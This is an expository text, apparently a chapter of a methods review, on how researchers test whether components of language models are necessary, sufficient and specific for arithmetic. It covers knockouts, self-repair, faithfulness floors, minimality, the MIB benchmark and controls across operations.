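Kumar and colleagues looked for subspaces that represent particular quantities, such as an operand, a digit of the answer or a carry. They grouped the problems by the value of the quantity, averaged the states in each group, and kept the directions along which these averages differed more than expected by chance. The typical subspace had nine dimensions out of 4,096. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they removed such subspaces at one layer. Each figure is an average over several basic quantities.

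| Model and operation | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Middle layer (14 or 16) | Layer 20 or 24 | Layer 24 or 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, addition | −1.9 | −15.6 | −53.0 | −17.1 | −12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, addition | 0.0 | 0.0 | −28.3 | −6.4 | −15.3 |
| Pythia 6.9B, addition | −0.5 | −1.5 | −47.3 | −19.1 | −29.5 |
| GPT-J, multiplication | +0.1 | −8.5 | −14.6 | −5.9 | −8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiplication | 0.0 | −0.7 | −3.2 | −3.7 | −2.4 |
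| Pythia 6.9B, multiplication | −0.6 | −9.4 | −26.4 | −6.2 | −5.6 |

The zeros at layers 4 and 8 are consistent with Llama needing the operands to add, because attention can still bring the operands to the "=" position in later layers. A subspace knockout therefore tests whether the model needs the information at the position and layer where it is removed. The large effect at layer 16 fits the evidence that heads in layers 15 and 16 deliver the operands in closely related models.

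The random control has two limitations. Kumar and colleagues compared the change in the answer's logit with the average change from removing five random subspaces of equal dimension. For the basic quantities, removing the chosen subspace lowered the logit by 0.85 more on average than removing the random ones. But they made no such comparison for the accuracy losses in the table, and with only five draws, the p-value for any one chosen subspace couldn't fall below 1/6.

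The unrelated directions removed as a control should match the tested directions both in number and in how much of the state's variation they carry. Nine random directions out of 4,096 carry about 0.2% of the variation on average, whereas the researchers chose the tested directions because the state varies systematically along them. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their control doesn't match this variation.

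It is also hard to say which quantity the model needs. Between 78% and 91% of pairs of quantities had subspaces that overlapped more than chance would predict, so removing the subspace for the units digit may also remove part of an operand or a carry. Kumar and colleagues say that showing necessity would require removing every representation of a quantity at once.

### When the rest of the network compensates

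A knockout produces a false negative when later components make up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. One can detect it by comparing the component's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the component's output adds to the answer's logit when everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the component is removed and the later layers are recomputed. Removing a head that directly adds 0.5 to the logit should lower it by at least 0.5, since later layers also lose any information they took from the head, so a smaller drop suggests self-repair.

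*The Hydra Effect* reports that removing a layer often lowers the answer's logit by less than the layer's direct effect on it. The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a named athlete plays. When the researchers replaced one attention layer's output, a later attention layer often added more to the answer's logit than usual. Some late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's logit also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

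Whole layers are large components, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the analysis with single heads and ordinary text, in several families of models. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If removing a head takes away a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so that removing a helpful head made the right token more likely. One therefore can't correct the result of a knockout by assuming that later layers restore a fixed share of the effect.

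Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to a step that involves no backup component at all. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the final state by a number S that grows with the size of that state. Removing a head often makes the state smaller, and dividing by a smaller number S′ then amplifies everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

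If the original logit is 15, the lost direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. For one head of a small Pythia model, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the examined tokens with resample ablation and on all of them with zero ablation.

Later layers may also respond because they normally cancel some of what the component adds. The preprint *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, even when nobody intervenes. The next layer also adjusts the strength of its correction to what the previous layer added. Removing a layer would then leave the next layer less to correct, so the net loss would be smaller than the removed layer's direct effect.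 Numbers were among the tokens with the most corrections, though the paper measured this in general text, not on sums.

The clearest evidence of compensation in arithmetic comes from the heads that carry C in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*. Besides the main head in layer 15, another head in the same layer and one in layer 16 attend to C. Removing the second layer-15 head alone reduced accuracy only to 0.980, and removing the layer-16 head alone had no visible effect. Removing both layer-15 heads reduced accuracy to 0.414, and removing all three heads reduced it to 0.121. The losses from removing each head separately add up to about 27 percentage points, while the loss from removing all three together is 88.

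Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so the second head's output is the same whether or not the main head is present. Removing the main head instead makes the later layers depend more on that output. When the researchers gave the second head its activation from a problem with a different C, the logit of that problem's answer rose by 0.221 in the intact model and by 0.762 once they had removed the main head. The layer-16 head comes later and could change its output in response to the removal, but these tests don't show whether it does. As with the toy circuits, measuring by accuracy may also exaggerate the interaction.

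The remedy is to remove likely backups together with the candidate. But removing more heads makes it easier to break the model, especially if the researcher keeps adding heads to the group until something fails. The final group should therefore be compared with random sets of heads on held-out data. The C heads still lack this control.

### When removal breaks something else

A knockout gives a false positive when the damage comes from the intervention itself or from losing something that every task needs. For example, zeroing the layer-20 MLP made the model fail on 26 of the 99 sums, but replacing its activations with their averages made the model fail on only 19. At least some of the damage from zeroing may therefore come from putting the model in an unusual state, as Li and Janson's results on spoofing suggest.

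Partial removal can give misleading results, as it did for the head that carries A. Removing the whole head left accuracy at 0.192, but blocking only its attention to A left it at 0.101. In the second case, the head still produced an output without the information it normally carries, which may have caused errors in later layers. Partial removal isn't always more harmful, since removing the whole head lowered accuracy more for the two heads that carry B and C.

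Both examples are reasons to run a knockout with several replacement values and report how far each value moves the activation from its usual range. Kumar and colleagues note that their random subspaces don't control for this distance.

Varying the number of components removed can show how concentrated the effect is. In Yu and Ananiadou's experiment on early layers, removing 510 neurons lowered accuracy by 43.4%, removing 1,953 lowered it by 53.9%, removing 10,426 lowered it by 68.4%, and removing 51,980 lowered it by 98.7%. The first 510 neurons removed lowered accuracy more than the last 41,554 did. But 51,980 is 30% of all neurons in those layers, and removing that many at random might also destroy the model's arithmetic. Yu and Ananiadou ran their random control only at 1,953 neurons. Repeating it at every size would show over what range removing the chosen neurons does more damage than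 removing random ones. Both sets of removals should be scored on a continuous measure, because accuracy can collapse suddenly, as in the ten-neuron example.

None of these three studies of arithmetic appears to have checked how its knockouts affected unrelated text. This check matters because a knockout can damage other abilities, as when Park and colleagues impaired a model's mathematics by zeroing trivia heads. The researcher can run the same knockout while the model processes prose without numbers, copies a number, or continues a list such as "34, 35, 36". If performance on prose drops as much as on addition, the component is probably necessary for language in general. If the model still handles prose but can't copy "34", it probably needs the component to handle numbers, whether or not it has to add them.

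## Keeping only the component: tests of sufficiency and minimality

A keep-only test is the reverse of a knockout. The researcher ablates everything outside the candidate circuit and checks how well the model still does arithmetic. If it still answers 86 to "34+52=", the circuit is sufficient for that sum, given the values she substituted for everything else.

### Choosing the floor

Researchers usually report the result of a keep-only test as faithfulness:

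faithfulness = (circuit − floor) / (full model − floor)

Here "circuit" is the model's performance when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and "floor" is its performance when the circuit is ablated too. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and a score of 0 means it does no better than the floor. Scores above 1 are possible because ablation can remove components that work against the right answer.

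The same circuit can get very different scores with different floors. In a hypothetical example, a model scores 1.0 on some measure of arithmetic. It scores 0.2 with every head and MLP ablated, but 0.7 with only the late MLP layers ablated, because the heads and the early layers still supply useful information. A researcher picks a few hundred neurons in the late MLPs, ablates all the other neurons in those layers, and gets 0.95.

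| What the researcher ablates | Performance | Faithfulness, floor 0.2 | Faithfulness, floor 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All late MLP neurons except the chosen ones | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| All late MLP neurons | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Every head and MLP | 0.20 | 0.00 | −1.67 |

With the floor at 0.2, an empty circuit (one with no late neurons) already scores 0.63, and the chosen neurons seem to account for nearly all of the model's arithmetic. With the floor at 0.7, the empty circuit scores 0 and the chosen neurons score 0.83. The higher floor suits this experiment better, because the run that produces it and the keep-only run differ only in the neurons under test.

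If a paper uses the lower floor but also gives the empty circuit's score, e, readers can convert any score s themselves:

s′ = (s − e) / (1 − e)

In the example, this is (0.9375 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.83.

A floor that is too low makes keep-only results look stronger and knockout results look weaker. In this model, removing every late MLP neuron still leaves a faithfulness of 0.63, so a knockout that destroyed everything the late MLPs contribute would look like a loss of little more than a third.

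### Six heads and 200 neurons per layer

Nikankin and colleagues searched for an arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B using 100 prompts per operation and tested it on another 100. They patched each head and MLP with its activation from a random problem, which could involve a different operation, and measured the relative-probability effect. In the keep-only test, they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over all problems with operands from 0 to 300. The average covers the four operations equally, so it doesn't indicate which one to perform. The circuit has to supply that information, and it includes a head in layer 2 that attends to the operator.

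| | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads kept | 6 | 6 | 20 | 6 |
| Faithfulness | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The four lists together contain 22 different heads, about 2% of the model's 1,024. Multiplication needs the most heads and still has the lowest score. This fits Yu and Ananiadou's finding in an older Llama model that no single head mattered much for multiplication.

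These circuits are small only in their number of heads, since each keeps all 32 MLPs, which hold most of the model's weights. Nikankin and colleagues therefore ran a second test, keeping only the 200 neurons with the largest effects in each MLP from layer 16 onwards (about 1.5% of each layer, or 3,200 neurons in total), chosen separately for each operation. They report that this was enough for high faithfulness. In the first MLP, which adds information about each number before the heads move it, about 1% of the neurons were enough.

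The neuron test also ablated the heads outside the circuit, which makes it stricter than a test that leaves all attention intact. But the score's lower baseline is still a run with everything ablated, so the score includes whatever the early MLPs and the kept heads contribute without the late neurons. Nikankin and colleagues don't appear to have repeated the test with random neurons, which would have shown how much the score depends on the choice of neurons.

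Their measure of performance, the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit, also makes the faithfulness score hard to interpret. The ratio equals 1 whenever the model is right. Suppose the ratio is 0.5 with everything ablated. If the right answer has a logit of 19.6 in the keep-only run and a wrong answer has the highest logit, 20, then the ratio is 0.98 and faithfulness is 0.96, yet the model gives the wrong answer. If this happened on every prompt, the circuit would have a faithfulness of 0.96 and an accuracy of zero. The real circuit probably answers many prompts correctly, but a faithfulness of 0.96 doesn't mean that it gets 96% of them right. Reporting accuracy alongside faithfulness would show how often the circuit is right.

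### Neurons shared by symbols, code and word problems

Naganna and colleagues used the same measure in their preprint to ask whether a model relies on the same neurons however a problem is written. They gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. For each operation, they ranked the late MLP neurons by their effects in each format, then kept those near the top of all three lists. In Llama-3-8B, the three lists overlapped most when each contained 50 to 100 neurons per layer. The shared set they then classified has 784 neurons for addition, about 0.3% of the neurons in layers 16 to 31.

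The keep-only test replaced the other neurons in those layers with their averages. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness approached that of the full model with roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer. It rose more gradually for multiplication and division. The knockout test ablated only the shared neurons, and faithfulness fell quickly. Keeping random sets of the same size gave lower faithfulness, and ablating them made little difference. The two smaller models showed the same pattern.

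Naganna and colleagues plot these scores but do not tabulate them, and the circuit sizes are ambiguous. They write that they kept only the top 200 neurons in each layer for later analyses, so it is unclear how they tested circuits of up to 500. The sizes may also be those of the separate lists for each format, in which case the shared set is smaller.

Their third experiment used up to 600 operand pairs that the model answered correctly when the problem was written in code or in words, but incorrectly when it was written in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one.

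| Operation | Failures repaired in Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | more than 97%, with about 50 neurons per layer |
| Multiplication | 80–85% |
| Division, from word problems | about 90% |
| Division, from code | varies, and falls as the set grows |

Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons repaired almost none of the failures. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from wrong activations in a shared circuit rather than from different circuits.

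The repairs are impressive, but they don't establish that conclusion. By the last third of the network, the successful run has already computed the answer, and many of the copied neurons promote it. Copying them may simply write that answer into the failed run. This would work whether the failed run had used the same neurons badly, used other neurons, or never received the operands. The same problem arose with the MLP in the toy both-circuit, whose saved output restored 86 although the MLP could not produce 86 without its heads.

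In one condition of the experiment, the copied activations came from a problem with different operands. If the model then gave that problem's answer, the neurons would be supplying a finished answer. Naganna and colleagues describe this condition but discuss only the matched and random conditions.

They offer better evidence for a shared circuit when they classify each neuron by the numerical pattern it responds to, such as results within a certain range. For addition, 53.9% of the shared neurons had exactly the same classification in all three formats, compared with 5.2% when the labels were shuffled. The average over the four operations was 30.6%, so many of the shared neurons respond to similar patterns in each format, but most do not match exactly.

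### What "necessary and sufficient" covers here

In their conclusion, Naganna and colleagues call the shared neurons "both necessary and sufficient for correct computation". Their keep-only test left all the attention heads and every MLP before layer 16 intact, so the model could still process the problem, identify the operation and move the operands to the last position. The test therefore shows only that the shared neurons are sufficient when those components are intact. They limit the claim to the late MLPs in their results, but not in their conclusion.

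The scores are harder to interpret because their floor comes from a run with every head and every MLP neuron ablated. An empty circuit in this experiment would still have all its heads and 16 layers of MLPs, so it could score well above zero, as in the invented example. Without the empty circuit's score, nobody can work out how much the shared neurons add.

The random sets partly make up for this. A small random set leaves the late MLPs almost entirely ablated, so it should score close to an empty circuit. The gap between the two curves is therefore a better guide to the shared neurons' contribution than the height of the upper curve. It is good evidence that the shared neurons matter more than typical neurons in the same layers. But the random sets match the shared neurons only in size, not in general importance.

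The choice of average also matters, and Naganna and colleagues don't say whether they averaged activations over all four operations together or over each one separately. If they used a separate average for addition, the ablated neurons would still carry the information that the operation is addition, so the shared neurons would not have to. The circuits in the two studies would then have had to do different things to get the same score.

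A defensible version of the claim is that, with attention and the first 16 layers intact, the shared neurons preserve more of the right answer's relative logit than random neurons do. To show that a circuit is sufficient for the whole calculation, researchers would also have to ablate the early layers and unused heads.

### Minimality

A circuit is minimal if removing any one of its components lowers its score by more than a stated tolerance. A requirement like this is needed because larger circuits pass keep-only tests more easily. Each component added to the circuit runs normally instead of receiving a substitute value.

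A minimal circuit is not always the smallest one. Suppose the logit for 86 must rise by at least 4 to make 86 the model's top answer. Neuron A adds 4, while B and C add 2 each. A alone is a minimal circuit, and so are B and C together. If a researcher starts with all three and deletes neurons one at a time, she will end up with B and C if she tries A first, but with only A if she tries B first.

She has to delete the neurons one after another because, as in the either-circuit, each of them looks unnecessary when tested separately.

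Nikankin and colleagues plotted faithfulness against the number of heads and chose the point where extra heads stopped helping much. This guards against a needlessly large circuit but doesn't show that every head in it is needed. A published circuit can contain many unneeded parts. Shi and colleagues tested one for comparing years and could delete about half its edges with little loss.

Comparing sizes also requires a common unit. Six heads and 32 MLPs are 38 components, but they contain most of the network's weights. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, counts edges. A whole head or MLP counts as all of its outgoing edges, and a fraction of its output counts as the same fraction of those edges. A circuit that keeps whole components therefore counts as large, because its size includes connections it may not use.

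### Scoring circuits of many sizes

The benchmark is mainly for comparing methods of finding circuits. Each method ranks a model's edges, and Mueller and colleagues use the ranking to build ten circuits, which contain from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. They measure each circuit's faithfulness on prompts that the method did not use in its search, then plot faithfulness against circuit size. This way, they do not have to defend any one choice of size.

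The arithmetic task consists of additions and subtractions with operands of up to two digits, written in six ways, such as "27+64=" and "The sum of 27 and 64 is:". The benchmark uses it only with Llama-3.1-8B, because GPT-2 small can't do the task and the other two models split numbers into digits.

Edges outside the circuit carry activations from a second prompt with random operands but the same operation. Performance is the logit difference between the answers to the two prompts. For "34+52=" and "20+41=", this is z₈₆ − z₆₁. The floor is a run in which every edge carries the second prompt's activations, so the model produces its output for "20+41=" and the difference is negative. If the difference is 6 in the full model and −6 at the floor, a circuit that gives 86 and 61 equal logits has a faithfulness of (0 + 6) / 12 = 0.5. In this example, a circuit therefore needs a faithfulness above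 0.5 to give 86 a higher logit than 61.

Mueller and colleagues summarize the curve in two numbers. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and a circuit can raise its CPR by outperforming the full model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, so 0 is best, and outperforming the full model worsens the score. They build the circuits for CPR from the edges with the highest scores, and those for CMD from the edges with the largest absolute scores, so that harmful components are included.

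The next table gives results for random rankings and two methods. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge without running every patch. The version with integrated gradients averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts, which makes the estimate more accurate.

| Ranking method | CPR, addition | CMD, addition | CPR, subtraction | CMD, subtraction |
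|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| With integrated gradients over the inputs | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.04 | 0.00 |

Random circuits seem to recover nothing at any size up to half the network's edges, so beating them is a low bar. CPR is the area under straight lines joining the scores at the ten sizes. A line that rises from 0 at 50% of the edges to 1 at 100% encloses an area of 0.25, which accounts for the random circuits' entire CPR. Mueller and colleagues averaged only three random rankings, too few for a meaningful p-value.

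Both numbers depend mostly on large circuits. Half of the area comes from circuits with more than 50% of the edges and only a tenth from those with less than 10%, so a method can score well without finding a good small circuit. The CMD values of 0.00 are more informative, because they round to zero only if faithfulness is within 0.25 of 1 when the circuit has 2% of the edges and within 0.07 when it has 10%. This is strong evidence that a small share of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B is enough to choose between the answers to two additions or two subtractions.

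It is weaker evidence that those edges are enough to add. Both prompts contain the same operation, so the ablated edges still carry the information that the problem is addition, and a circuit could score 1 without any component that processes the plus sign. A circuit that answered 87 could also score well, because the logit difference compares only two answers.

The scores also don't show whether a circuit is complete. Mueller and colleagues note that some researchers test this by ablating the circuit and measuring how badly the rest of the network performs. They doubt this is a good test, because removing part of a circuit is often enough to ruin performance. For the name task, they trained a small model to contain a known circuit, which lets them count missing edges directly, but they have no such model for arithmetic.

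Edge attribution patching without integrated gradients has a nearly perfect CMD but a poor CPR, possibly because it finds the important edges but often gets the sign of their effects wrong. A later result makes this explanation plausible. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. One team noticed that some edges had positive scores in one sample of prompts and negative scores in another. The team resampled its training prompts many times and dropped the edges whose sign was unstable.

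On hidden test prompts for arithmetic, that team's full method, which also selected edges differently, reached a CPR of 1.04 and a CMD of 0.01, compared with 0.99 and 0.00 for integrated gradients over the inputs. By these measures, methods have little room to improve on two-digit arithmetic. Arad and colleagues suggest that removing unstable edges makes circuits behave more like the full model, but the arithmetic scores alone can't show this.

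### How the ablation method changes the score

The benchmark fixes the ablation so that methods can be compared fairly. A single circuit can get a very different score if one changes it. The study *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices:

- the units of the circuit, such as heads or neurons;
- whether to ablate a component's whole output or only single edges;
- the replacement value;
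- whether to ablate at every token or only at some;
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

Seven earlier studies had all used different combinations of ablation choices. The researchers tested how these choices affected the score of the published circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small, originally reported as 87%. Depending on the combination, the score ranged from below 0% to above 100%. It was lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when they ablated at every token than when they ablated only at the tokens specified in the circuit's description. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the averages.

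The score also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. The original score divides the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's average. One could instead compute the percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages. If the full model has differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts and the circuit has 2 and 1, the first method gives 1.5/2.25, or 67%. The second averages 50% and 200% to give 125%. The second method also gave much higher scores on the name task.

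An average can hide large differences between prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports that the name circuit matched the model well on average but not on many individual prompts, and that its score on a few of these was tens of thousands of per cent. The paper recommends looking at the worst cases as well as the average. For arithmetic, this would mean plotting the circuit's score on every problem to see, for example, whether it fails on sums with a carry.

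Some of this sensitivity arises because the ablation method changes what the circuit has to do. One of the Tracr models, which computes the proportion of x's in a sequence, has an edge that carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resample ablation leaves them unchanged, and the circuit needs the edge only under zero ablation. Three search methods had seemed to make mistakes on the Tracr models because the circuits they were compared against assumed zero ablation. All three found the correct circuits when judged by resample ablation.

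The operator plays the same role in arithmetic, since a circuit has to carry information about the plus sign only if the replacement values come from prompts with more than one operation. Which circuit counts as the addition circuit therefore depends on the choice of replacement values, and a paper should state what its circuit was required to compute.

Later work has dealt with the problem mainly by holding the choices fixed. Mueller and colleagues assign each prompt a fixed partner and use the same ablation to score every method. This makes the scores comparable but favours methods that search with that ablation. On arithmetic, edge attribution patching has an average CMD of 0.01 when it searches with activations from the partner prompts and 0.06 with average activations. In 2026, Zhang, Geng and colleagues found that the name circuit's score still depended heavily on the replacement value,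 which suggests that the original problem remains.

Both neuron studies of arithmetic report keep-only scores for mean ablation alone, so it is unclear whether their circuits would score as well under resample ablation.

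## Specificity across operations

Before naming a circuit after an operation, a researcher also has to run the knockout and keep-only tests on the other operations and on tasks that involve numbers but no calculation.

### A table of circuits and operations

A researcher can search for a separate set of components for each operation, using the same method and set size. She then ablates each set on held-out problems from every operation and records how far the log-probability of the right answer falls, in nats. The numbers in this table are invented.

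| Ablated set | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Addition" set | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "Multiplication" set | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Each set is named only for the problems the researcher used to find it. Ablating the "addition" set reduces performance on subtraction almost as much as on addition, but only a quarter as much on multiplication and division, so it is an addition-and-subtraction set. If she had tested it only on addition and multiplication, she would have had no reason to doubt the name.

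Each column compares the sets on the same problems. Ablating the "addition" set reduces performance on addition six times as much as ablating the "multiplication" set does. The two ablations reduce performance on division by about the same amount, so she can't tell from this table whether the model has components that matter mainly for division. To find out, she needs a set selected on division problems. A complete table would have a row for each of the four operations and one for random sets of the same size. She also needs the random sets to test whether a difference within a row is larger than chance would produce.

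Any mean activations used for ablation should be averaged over equal numbers of problems from all four operations. Means taken from addition problems alone would still encode that the operation is addition. This is correct on addition prompts but misleading on subtraction prompts, so the ablation would reduce performance more on subtraction, for a reason unrelated to what the components normally do.

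### Single and double dissociation

In neuropsychology, two abilities dissociate when damage impairs one and spares the other. The preprint *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) cites a study of patients who had lost much of their grammar but could still do arithmetic. Taken alone, this result is a single dissociation. A double dissociation would also require patients who speak grammatically but can't calculate.

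In the invented table, damaging the "multiplication" set raises the loss by 0.9 nats on multiplication and 0.4 on division. This is a single dissociation, because the table has no set whose damage harms division more than multiplication. Multiplication may be more fragile in this model, so that any damage harms it more than division.

Suppose the right answer leads the best wrong answer by 5 logits on addition and 0.5 on division, and an ablation reduces both margins by 1. The model still gets every addition right but now gets every division wrong, even though both margins shrink equally. Measuring the change in loss instead of accuracy has the same problem. If only one wrong answer has non-negligible probability, the ablation increases the loss by 0.01 nats on addition and 0.50 nats on division.

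Addition and multiplication do show a double dissociation in the table, and a difference in difficulty can't easily explain it. If each set had a general importance and each operation a general fragility, the costs would follow

cost(set, operation) = importance(set) × fragility(operation)

The performance loss for the "addition" set is four times as large on addition as on multiplication, so under this formula the same ratio must hold for the "multiplication" set. That set's loss of 0.9 on multiplication would imply a loss of 3.6 on addition, but the table lists 0.2.

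Among the heads that Yu and Ananiadou removed from Llama-7B, one mattered mainly for addition and hardly at all for division, while another showed the reverse. The intact model was much better at addition than at division, but that difference can't explain the opposite patterns. The evidence for separating addition from subtraction is weaker, because removing the addition head also considerably harmed subtraction.

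Even a double dissociation shows only that two sets of components do different things, and the difference may have little to do with the operations. For example, multiplication usually produces larger answers than addition. If one set of neurons promotes numbers below 100 and another promotes numbers above 200, ablating the first would mainly harm addition and ablating the second would mainly harm multiplication, even if neither set adds or multiplies.

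### Matching the operations

One remedy is to use problems with the same answer, such as 30+18, 60−12, 6×8 and 96÷2, which all make 48. A component that only promotes the token 48 should then matter about equally for all four. But the operands differ, so a component that handles small operands could look specific to multiplication. The researcher can avoid this by using the same operands for every operation, such as 12 and 3, but then the answers differ (15, 9, 36 and 4). She can't match both operands and answers, so she should run both versions. If a difference between operations appears in only one version, it probably depends on the numbers.

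She should also match the operations on how well the intact model does:

1. Run the model on a large pool of problems for each operation. Record whether it is right and its margin, which is the right answer's logit minus the highest logit of any wrong answer.
2. Keep the problems it gets right, so that baseline accuracy is 100% for every operation.
3. Sort these problems into bands by margin, for example 0 to 1 logits, 1 to 2, and so on.
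4. Take the same number of problems from a given band for every operation. The operation with the fewest problems in that band sets the limit.
5. Check that the average log-probability of the right answer is now similar across operations.

All this has to happen before she ablates anything, so that the results can't influence which problems she keeps.

Matching changes which problems the comparison covers. GPT-J solves far more multiplications than divisions, so a matched sample might contain the harder multiplications and the easier divisions, and a contrast between them may not hold for typical problems. A researcher can instead use more of the data by plotting how much the ablation reduces performance against the margin, with one curve for each operation. If a component matters more for addition than for the other operations, the addition curve should lie above the others at the same margin.

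### What the control tasks rule out

Other operations are only one kind of control. A component may also matter for addition because it reads numbers, produces them, or supports language use in general. The table lists controls for these possibilities. For each control, it gives the explanation that becomes unlikely if an ablation harms addition but not performance on the control.

| Control task | Example | Explanation it helps to rule out |
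|---|---|---|
| Another operation | "52−34=" | The component serves any calculation with two numbers |
| Copying a number | "Paul has 34 pens and 52 apples. How many apples does Paul have?" | It finds numbers in the prompt or makes number tokens more likely |
| Spelling out the expression | "The spelled-out form of 52+34 is" | It only reads the numbers and the sign |
| Factual recall | "Paris is the capital of" | The model needs it to answer any question |
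| General text | Prose without numbers | The ablation damages the model as a whole |

The control tasks should be about as hard as the arithmetic, because damage to the network can impair performance on a hard task without affecting an easy one. In Kisako and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B spells out expressions with 100% accuracy and solves 96.0% of the calculations. They don't report the margins, which could differ far more than the accuracies.

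The scoring also affects what a control can rule out. Kisako and colleagues' main experiments score only the first token of each answer. When the task is to spell out "52+34" in words, that token is "fifty", which the model can produce without processing the plus sign. Testing whether the model still processes the sign requires scoring the whole phrase.

Another useful control keeps the sum in the prompt but changes the task. Bertolazzi and colleagues gave four models worked solutions containing statements such as "5+8=16" and asked them whether each solution was valid. In all four, the judgement depended heavily on attention heads that check whether the stated numbers agree. These heads are in earlier layers than those that do most of the calculation. If ablating a component stops a model from computing 13 but not from rejecting 16, the model probably doesn't need that component for every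 prompt that contains a sum.

### Four operators and two controls in GPT-J

Stolfo and colleagues patched each MLP of GPT-J at the last position, changing the operands but keeping the operator. The effect peaked at layers 19 and 20 for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They conclude that this part of the model matters for arithmetic regardless of the operator. The height of the peak varied by operation, which they link to how well GPT-J answers each kind of problem.

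The common peak is good evidence against each operation having its own layer. It does not show whether the operations have their own neurons, because each patch replaced the output of a whole MLP. Addition and division could depend on entirely different neurons in layer 19 and still produce the same peak. Stolfo and colleagues did not compare the operations at the level of neurons.

The study compared arithmetic with two other tasks. One asked for a number stated in the prompt, for example in a question about Paul's apples. The other asked for six kinds of facts, such as which country a city is the capital of. The late MLPs at the last position accounted for 40.2% of the total MLP effect on arithmetic, but only 8.7% of the effect on number retrieval and 4.2% of the effect on facts.

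These figures suggest that the late MLPs have a special role in arithmetic, but their share of the effect could also be lower on number retrieval because the other MLPs have larger effects there. Suppose the late MLPs account for 4 of 10 units of effect on arithmetic, or 40%. If they account for the same 4 units on retrieval, while the other MLPs account for 42, their share falls to 8.7%. The strongest effects on the retrieval task were elsewhere, at the word for the object in question. The size of the late effect on each task would therefore be more informative than its share.

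The comparison of neurons in layer 19 avoids this problem. Stolfo and colleagues ranked the 4,096 outputs of the layer's MLP, which they call neurons, by their effect on each task, then compared the top 400 between tasks. Two random lists of 400 would share 9.8% of their members on average.

| Tasks compared | Overlap of the top 400 |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits and in number words | 50% |
| Arithmetic and number retrieval | 22–23% |
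| Arithmetic and factual recall | 9–10% |

Arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words share half of their top neurons, even though their answers are different tokens, such as "12" and "twelve". Digit arithmetic shares less than half as many with number retrieval, although both produce digits, so output tokens alone can't explain which neurons are shared. But the overlap between arithmetic and retrieval is more than twice what chance would produce, so some of the top neurons probably help produce numbers in general. Stolfo and colleagues point out that these overlaps don't reflect the size of each neuron's effect. If a few neurons account for most of the effect, it matters much more whether those few are shared than whether the other several hundred are.

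### Overlap between addition and subtraction neurons

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, compared addition and subtraction directly in Llama-3-8B. They looked for neurons that respond to the digits in one position, using sums without carries. For the units position, they grouped problems by their pair of units digits, so that 347+231 and 217+651 fall in the same group because both have 7 and 1. They then scored each neuron by

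F = variation between groups / variation within groups

A high score means that the neuron's activation depends strongly on the pair of digits in that position. The neurons in each layer were ranked separately for addition and subtraction, and the top 100 from each ranking were compared.

Averaged over layers 15 to 24, the 100-neuron lists for addition and subtraction shared 19% of their neurons for the units digit, 9.2% for the tens and 19.8% for the hundreds. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the two operations use largely distinct neurons, which fits these figures. The overlap is still more than ten times what chance would produce, because each layer has roughly 14,000 neurons and two random lists of 100 would share less than 1%. Addition and subtraction therefore appear to share a substantial number of neurons, although many are specific to one operation.

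The overlap also varied widely between layers, which the averages don't show. For the hundreds position, it was 45% in layer 20 and zero in layer 24. The two operations could share neurons at one stage of the calculation and use different ones at another.

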